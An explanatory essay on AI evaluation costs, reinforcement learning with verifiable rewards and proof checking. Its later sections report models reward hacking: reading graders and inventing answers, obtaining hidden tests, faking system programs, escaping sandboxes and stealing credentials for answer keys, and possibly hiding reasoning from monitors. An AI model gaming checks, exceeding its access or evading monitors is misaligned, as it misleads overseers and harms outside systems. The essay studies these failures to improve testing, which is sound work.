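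Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that testers should publish the whole curve of performance against computing power, and that companies' safety policies should allow for realistic heavy use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of what is realistic. In October, the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If each run used a day's worth, six runs on each of fifty tasks (300 runs) would cost $720,000 at the median and $6.9 million at the 90th percentile. This is only a rough guide, because researchers probably spread a day's spending over several tasks, but it suggests that computing can cost about as much as the human timings.

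A July 2026 note by METR describes ways to reduce the curve to one number. The "expenditure horizon", for example, is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same money. On most tasks today, models do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, so the two curves cross. Once a model does better at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the measure has no finite value.

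### Reading what the model did

A score gives little information about how a model reached its result, so testers also read transcripts. AISI estimates that week-long work takes billions of tokens. Using the common rule of thumb of three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read 13 million tokens and about 25 working years to read a billion.

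Long runs are also too expensive to repeat often. If a model succeeds half the time, a success rate based on five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. This makes it more important to read the transcripts, which can show whether a failure came from a missing password or from bad reasoning, although they cannot make up for the small number of runs.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that AISI and Meridian Labs have built to help. The tool numbers the model's outputs in order and places everything else on that timeline. Ordinary software extracts the recorded facts, such as token use and messages from people. AI judges then label what the model was doing at each point, using categories the testers chose beforehand. A reviewer can click on any label to see the passage behind it.

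The researchers tried Transect on a single run, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. Its brief came from an unpublished paper by human researchers. The agent started 79 sub-agents to work on parts of the job, and they produced 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. Transect labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the new tokens, while developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000.

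This helps someone judge whether AI can do original research, because a finished paper might not show how little of the work went into ideas. But each output received only one main label, so Transect may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed during work labeled as something else.

The judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every output five times. It gave 82% of outputs the same research label all five times, so the labels were fairly reliable. Pilditch and colleagues did not check the labels' validity against independent human labels.

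Parallel work was harder to follow. Transect found 922 cases in which one part of the system opened a file that another had written, but it could not determine the purpose of 558. It can point a reviewer to the parts of a transcript worth reading, but the evidence so far does not show that it could replace the reviewer.

### How far falling prices help

The best counterargument is that AI quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a test run that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 next year with a model of the same ability. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition.

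These price declines also make it cheaper to have AI models read the transcripts. They help less with testing the newest abilities, because the estimates are for the price of reaching a fixed score, and a tester can switch to a cheaper model only after one has reached that score. To find out what the newest model can do, the tester has to pay for that model and give it harder tasks.

If AISI's relation between human time and tokens holds, the two trends in task length imply that tasks at the models' limit will need roughly four to seven times as many tokens each year. The upper figure comes from the doubling time of 131 days, which multiplies time horizons by about 6.9 a year. Unless the newest models' price per token falls as fast, the computing bill for testing them will rise. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, similarly finds that a fixed level of ability gets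 much cheaper, but the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of timing people on the tasks.

The falling price of using AI also makes expensive tests more valuable. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, and argues that it would be worth paying for because new abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures.

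This matters when a developer concludes that an attack is possible but too expensive to worry about. If the attack costs $23,000 in computing now and the 13-fold decline applies to it, it will cost about $1,800 in a year and $140 in two.

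## Rewards that a program can check

Grading is often the cheapest part of a test when a program can do it. The twelve hidden tests for the hotel's booking software run in seconds, and a developer can run them a million times without hiring anybody. Developers therefore also use such checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

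### One training step

Suppose a developer trains a model on the leap-day bug. The model makes 16 separate attempts. Each one earns a reward r, which is 1 if all twelve hidden tests pass and 0 if any fails. Say four attempts pass. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward into a score called the advantage:

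A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure scores −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. It doesn't identify which steps mattered, so if the successful attempts included a pointless detour, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, unless the detour was just as common in the failures.

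*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this process at scale. To train a first version of its reasoning model, the company ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. A program marked all of these attempts, about 5.3 million, by simple rules. In mathematics it compared the final answer with a known one, and in programming it ran test cases. The training algorithm limited how much a single step could change the model.

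A success scores higher when successes are rarer. *SPPO* (2026) gives the score for a success as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A success scores 3.87 if it is the only one in 16 attempts, but 0.26 if 15 of the 16 succeed.

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), the same expression that gives the information in a test question, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) showed that the improvement they could guarantee from a task is proportional to this variance. They then trained models only on problems of medium difficulty, replacing any that the model solved too often or too rarely. This raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks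 by more than 4 percentage points compared with unfiltered training.

Training and testing don't match exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation boosts rare results, so the strength of the training signal varies with √(p(1 − p)), according to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026). A task that a model solves 2% of the time provides 28% of the maximum training signal, but only 8% of the maximum information as a test question. But 16 attempts at such a task will still all fail 72% of the time. Developers, like testers, therefore need harder tasks as models improve.

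### Why checking can be easier than solving

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even if it took an hour to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results track quality closely. Ideally, the checks also rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

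Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei notes that verifying a new diet takes years, even though inventing one takes only a moment. But people can often make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key that makes a competition problem trivial to mark.

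| Work to check | Time for one check | Main cost | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Usually seconds or minutes | Computing | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
| Software fix with unit tests | Seconds or minutes | Writing the tests beforehand | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
| Essay | Hours, if the reader checks the facts | The reader's time | Whether another good reader would agree |
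| Research direction | Months or years | Experiments and salaries | Whether another direction would have led further |

It is easy to overrate a check, because software has to handle every input it might receive, including those an attacker chooses, while a set of tests covers only a few. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether an attacker could steal the passwords or whether the site would keep working if a million people logged in at once.

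Wei's evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. He points out that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of those proposed so far. But he adds that hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. Researchers would therefore see the same pattern even if AI were improving just as fast at work that is hard to verify.

### New ability or greater reliability

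Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They used it as the last of several training stages, on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check. This stage raised their largest model's score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 59.9% to 67.3%. Two months later, DeepSeek applied the method directly to a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose much more, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

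Researchers disagree about whether such a gain means that training gave the model new abilities or made it succeed more often at things it could already do occasionally. To tell these apart, they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k should hardly change when k is large.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models in one attempt, but often fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar.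 Training seemed to make the models favour approaches that already worked over less common ones that would have solved other problems. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model whether it had few attempts or many.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When the researchers counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, training helped at every k. The objection is fair in mathematics, where faulty reasoning can produce the right answer. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved on one benchmark and found correct reasoning for 24 of them. Luck also can't explain their programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full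 set of tests.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting the gains of 20 released models into three parts. The first came from finishing within the token limit, and the second from being right more often after finishing. The third came from problems that the trained model solved but the original model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus problems where the reverse was true. This third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Where the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing, and a larger token budget let the original model close most of that gap. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five of those successes held up.

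The best evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities comes from an experiment with an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

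It did so by merging steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". Nobody had shown it such shortcuts, and the reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether the steps were valid. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They looked in nine circuits for a shortcut that the model had never seen or needed in training, and the trained model used it correctly in seven.

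Yang's method would probably attribute part of this gain to finishing within the token limit, since the original model's usual approach was too long to fit. But the trained model saved tokens by inventing valid new steps, which is more than writing less. These shortcuts also depended on the model's early training, and never appeared reliably when it contained few chains of simplifying steps.

*KARL* (2026) reports gains in a more practical setting, for a model that searches large collections of documents. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the base model did with 16. In a related experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times became partly solved after training. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the change would happen without training. If a model has a 5% chance on a question and fails it 16 times, it still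 has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. The first result is harder to attribute to luck, but 16 attempts are far fewer than Yue and colleagues gave their base models.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the published experiments, most of the gain is in reliability, but training can also combine simple skills into methods that the original model would almost never have produced. Whether the original model already had the ability to produce them depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that with astronomically many attempts, even random typing would find the answer. Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the far larger training runs at leading companies.

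Greater reliability alone can cause problems for testers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of failing all 16 attempts in a test. More training on similar tasks might then make that success routine, and testers would have had no warning from the earlier test.

### Training and testing on the same kind of task

Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, and benchmark builders choose the same kinds of task, because such grading is fast and cheap. Scores may therefore rise fastest where progress is easiest to see, and anyone who treats a benchmark as a fair sample of all work will overestimate the model.

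Suppose a round of training raises a model's success rate by 30 percentage points on tasks that a program can grade and by 10 points on everything else. Its score will rise by 28 points on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are gradable by a program, but its success rate will rise by only 16 points on a job where 30% of the work is. The gap arises because the benchmark contains too much of what the model practised, even though the model has not cheated and no test questions have leaked.

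Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this argument. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

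All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have trained their models intensively. Epoch AI reasonably warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way, but its analysis included no measure of such tasks, so it cannot show that progress there was slower. At about the same time as developers expanded training on checkable answers, they also began to let models reason at length and to spend more computing power on each answer. Any of these changes could account for part of the acceleration.

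Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, even though a program can grade this work too. The measure was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five chances to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on tasks like these, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If that explanation is right, faster progress depends on which tasks developers train on, and being easy to grade only makes a task more likely to be chosen.

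One analyst looked for the same kind of effect within METR's time-horizon suite and found very little. An AI model rated each task on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a model could easily check its own score as it worked, or whether the task resembled common training material. The analyst compared these ratings with how much better or worse four leading models did than the task's length would predict. Hardly any feature made a clear difference. The strongest result was for whether a model could solve the task by combining known approaches, and it was barely significant on one of the analyst's measures.

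This counts against a simple rule that models do best wherever checking is easy. It is weaker evidence against the broader selection argument, because a program can grade every task in the suite, so the comparison leaves out tasks that a program can't grade.

Skills also carry over from one subject to another. The models Yang studied had trained mainly on competition mathematics, with little or no physics. All 16 that rarely ran out of tokens became more reliable at physics, by about 3 percentage points on average. The gain in competition mathematics was about 8 points, for a slightly different group of models. A program could check the physics answers too, so this result doesn't show that skills transfer to work without a checkable answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites research in which reasoning learned from checkable tasks helped much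 less with general questions.

### Proof checkers as graders

The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence that a good grader can keep up with better models. Lean's kernel, a small program, grades a proof by checking each step against basic axioms. It checks a student exercise the same way it checks a result that nobody could have found unaided. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and Scientific American reported that this proof had also been certified in Lean.

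A proof checker can usefully check a language model's work because the two make very different kinds of error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, like any software, has had bugs. People have therefore written versions of its kernel in several programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several independent checkers within about a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not carry malicious code from the original files.

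A checker can still approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In ordinary arithmetic, if a − b = 0, then a = b. But in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who forgot this when entering the theorem would have written a false statement, and Lean would accept a disproof of it. Such mistakes are easier to make in longer statements, and a model in training might learn to look for them.

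The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the proved statement matches it exactly. Two comparison tools also confirmed that nobody had swapped in an easier claim. To accept the result, people had to trust the checkers and understand the statement and its definitions, but they didn't have to understand the argument. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, admits that he doesn't yet understand all of it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

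The same kind of check can be used to reward a model during training. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by reinforcement learning on about 80 million statements in Lean, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). Lean could check whatever proofs the system produced, so people or software only had to supply statements worth proving, not their proofs.

A correct proof of an unsolved conjecture is strong evidence of ability, because no published answer could have leaked into the training data. A failure is much less informative, because the conjecture may be false or beyond any known method. Each conjecture also works as a test only once, since later models can learn from the published proof. These limits make a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis unsuitable for comparing next year's models.

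Success in mathematics also doesn't settle how capable a model is elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Something like this would follow from the selection argument, since no other field has such a good automatic grader. To test this, evaluators would have to grade wedding plans, but reasonable people disagree about what makes a plan good.

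## Cheating on tests

A grading program can only check for signs that a model did the task, such as twelve passed tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward or score without doing the intended task. For example, a model that got hold of the hidden tests for the hotel's booking program could add code that recognises the test dates and returns the expected answers. All twelve tests would pass, but the next guest to book a room from 29 February would still lose the reservation.

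### What counts as cheating

Many undeserved passes have causes other than cheating. A model may make an honest error that the tests miss. For example, a fix that treats every fourth year as a leap year may pass all the tests and then fail in 2100, which is not a leap year. A model may also guess the right option in a multiple-choice exam, or replace the hotel's calendar arithmetic with a standard date library, a permitted shortcut that most programmers would take. Or it may copy a published fix because it misread its instructions as allowing this.

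*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines a hack as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. Taken literally, this would include the leap-year error, because the definition leaves out what the model knew. In a much clearer example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. The model read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

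In one cybersecurity benchmark from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, models have to attack a server through a particular software flaw. Some instead crashed the server by a generic method unrelated to the flaw, and the grader counted this as a success. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that this happened in at least 4.8% of attempts.

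A score should count only if it reflects the skill the test is meant to measure. This test was meant to measure skill at exploiting a known flaw, so a crash by other means should not count. Such a crash did not break the model's instructions, though, because they had not said that it must use the flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre then added that rule and relaxed another, which had stopped models from downloading the target's source code, as human security researchers often do.

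### How training rewards the false route

Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever passes the check. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 5% of its attempts, and in another 20% it finds a false solution that a flawed check accepts. Out of 100 attempts, 25 earn the reward and 20 of those are false, so training rewards the false route four times as often as the honest one. Each of the 25 gets the same advantage, +1.73, because the algorithm computes it from rewards alone.

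Training then widens the gap between false and honest solutions. In a toy model of training, each route has one adjustable number, and the share of attempts that take the route is proportional to e raised to that number. Each step changes the number by the route's current share times its advantage. After one step, false solutions rise from 20% of attempts to 34%, while honest ones rise from 5% to 6.6%. The pass rate rises from 25% to 41%, which looks like good progress, but about nine tenths of the gain comes from cheating. Real training takes smaller steps and adjusts billions of numbers, but it also favours the more common way to pass.

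Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the pass rate and the goal is honest solutions. If a model solves a task honestly in a share s of its attempts and cheats successfully in a share c, the fraction of passes that are honest is s/(s + c). In the example, this fraction falls from 20% to 16% in one step. Training has made a pass weaker evidence of an honest solution, even though the check is the same.

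Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found signs of this in four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest, which fits the explanation, since all of the models had trained on checkable coding and mathematics problems. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models struggled before training to get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat.

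A more capable model can cheat in more ways because it can find more loopholes. Suppose a task has ten loopholes and a model has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one in about 10% of attempts, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. If a stronger model has a 10% chance for each, it will find at least one in about 65% of attempts. Tools add more loopholes, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, singles out the ability to write and run code.

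Test designers may also not know how many loopholes their tests have. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov built a set of training tasks intended to have no single trick that would defeat them all. One of their models learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that reported success for every test.

But stronger models don't necessarily cheat more often, since they also solve more tasks honestly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each found an exception in one developer's models. It also cites a third study that found the opposite. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability.

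Some of the newest models rarely cheat. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide spread among recent models suggests that how often a model cheats depends more on its training than on its ability. Ability probably matters more for how elaborate the cheating is, and so for how hard it is to catch.

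### The model METR could not measure

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers that METR had not meant it to have. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

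| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | What the treatment assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The model would have done as well as in its other attempts |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | The model could have done the task honestly |

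Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if testers count cheating as failure, 83% if they count it as success, and 67% if they discard those three attempts. If the model would have solved the task in one of those three attempts with the loophole closed, its real success rate is 50%, which differs from all three results.

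METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense if a model cheats only when it is stuck, but it understates the ability of a model that takes a loophole because it is quicker. Cheating that METR misses still counts as success, so the results can also overstate a model's ability.

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The resulting figure is also more than nine times the length of the suite's longest task, far beyond what the suite can measure reliably.

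Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated removes a biased sample. Rogero cites evidence that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. The remaining attempts would then include too many in which the honest approach was going well, which pushes the estimate up. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the calculation hardly limits how high the true value could be.

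METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable judgement, but it rested on weaker evidence than the test should have provided, because the scores came from OpenAI and a trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it.

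The behaviour also appeared outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the rate at about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Only some of these cases would be reward hacking, because the count covers any action a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

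### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

A model that cheats during training might learn only a few tricks, or it might become willing to do other harmful things for a reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. They considered the result a plausible stand-in for what normal training might produce if Anthropic put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

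They then put the model in simulations of real security incidents. One was based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. The trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

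However, the model behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and did not reward misconduct. The researchers found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the task. Many ordinary tests of behaviour also have no visible score, and one of the researchers wrote that such tests would hardly have revealed the problem. Anthropic had a similar experience with its released models. In September 2026, after real cybersecurity incidents, it said it had seen no warning of misconduct that severe in its checks before release.

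Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of so much extra reinforcement learning. Results from other experiments are also less alarming. In Anthropic's earlier study, from November 2025, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, but researchers had first trained it on documents describing the cheats. When AISI repeated the experiment with open models, the models consistently learned to cheat but showed wider misconduct only some of the time.

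Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discover the cheats. Both learned to cheat often, including on new kinds of task. On six tests of wider misconduct taken from Anthropic's 2025 study, they showed almost none, apart from one failing that Kimi already had before training. When told during training that cheating was completely unacceptable, the models still cheated, and their other behaviour stayed the same.

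Yudelson and Ivanov's results are closer to those of Qi and colleagues than they look, because in both studies the cheating models misbehaved almost only where they could see or guess how to score. The open models often tried one exploit and stopped, while the Opus-sized model carried out long attacks. Greater ability could explain this difference, but so could more training or more realistic environments, and neither study separates these causes.

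### Remedies and their limits

Hidden tests are the easiest defence to add. In the earlier example, suppose extra hidden tests catch 90% of the false solutions. False solutions then pass in 2% of attempts instead of 20%, and honest solutions make up 71% of the passes instead of 20%. But further training will reinforce the false solutions that still pass. Hidden tests also work only if they stay hidden from the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to get information about some of METR's.

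Testers can also fix the tasks. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, and in its cybersecurity tests it limits access to installing software and visiting approved sites. This stops models from looking up answers, but it may also understate what they could do in real use with the internet. If the block is only partial, models may find other ways to cheat. Rogero notes that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some ways of fetching code from the website GitHub, their agents tried other commands.

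Broken tasks leave a model no honest way to succeed. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Telling models to skip any task they can't do can help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in the test with the empty file, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. The same instruction worked less well in coding.

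Transcript review catches cheating that the grader misses, but reviewers can't rely on a model's own account. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore combines an AI monitor with human review. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a detected cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds and says the checking delays its results.

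Suppose a model cheats in 5% of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 2% of the honest runs. People then have to read 64 transcripts, 19 of them false alarms, and the monitor still misses five cases of cheating. Those five runs would barely change an average score, but they could change a time horizon considerably if they were all on the longest tasks.

Rogero warns that if developers use such a monitor in training and penalise whatever it flags, models may learn to hide their reasoning while they continue to cheat. Developers would then lose a way to detect the cheating. METR similarly worries that a future model with fewer visible faults may only have become better at evading detection.

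### How much of the cheating comes from the instructions

Some of the measured cheating may be the testers' fault. METR says that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, and CAISI found that its own rules had been ambiguous. Many of the models AISI questioned described their cheating as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The scaffold may also affect how often models cheat. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to improve on published machine-learning results. With a standard scaffold, the rate of cheating ranged from 9.4% to 47.9%, depending on the model and the time allowed. With the team's own scaffold, which searches through many possible solutions, they detected no cheating. They did not establish which feature made the difference, or how often their checks missed cheating.

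Better wording has a mixed record of preventing cheating, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation. In a 2025 experiment by METR, which Rogero reproduces, models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when it also asked them not to cheat, and 95% when it asked them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. With 20 attempts per prompt, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, so these differences may be mostly noise, but the results show no sign of a large improvement.

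Bans on specific exploits work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly forbade the exact exploit, cheating almost disappeared in a test where models had to meet a sales quota, though it fell less in coding. But a tester who knew every exploit in advance could usually close the loopholes instead.

Direct evidence also suggests that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the cheating. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* notes that METR had tried its tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear, and models cheated anyway. AISI recorded cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

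The objection applies most strongly to treating a cheating rate as a fixed trait of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's tests, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Comparing models on the same tasks with the same instructions is safer, although a vague rule may still mislead some models more than others.

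The objection matters much less for a capability test, because whether the model misread the rules or ignored them, the testers have no valid attempt to score. To find out whether it could have done the task, they have to close the loophole, clarify the rule and run the test again.

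## Work that no program can grade

Suppose the owner of the hotel with the leap-day bug asks a model for a new cancellation policy. A program can check that the policy covers every type of booking, but not whether it is any good. The owner and the guests would probably disagree about that. The effect on bookings would take at least a season to show, and a wet summer could hide it. A policy that suits a hotel full of conference delegates might ruin one that depends on families who book a year ahead.

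Much professional work is hard to grade with a program because competent people disagree about its quality, its results come late, or its value depends on facts that nobody wrote into the instructions. Most jobs mix such work with work that a program can check. In a study, for example, software can confirm that the code runs and the totals add up, but not that the research question was worth asking.

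Benchmarks mostly leave out work that no program can grade. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original time-horizon tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily. Witkin concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That would follow only if skill at checkable tasks didn't carry over to other work, and testers can investigate whether it does.

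### What METR and OpenAI found

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on a new suite of harder tasks with checkable answers were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also set tasks that depend on judgement, including the one in which models designed new evaluations. Newsroom America describes another in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

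METR's staff judged none of the designs from the design task useful, yet METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar marks a passable design and METR's staff would use only something better. Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar stands for, so the ratings show that models have improved, but not how close they are to doing an evaluator's job.

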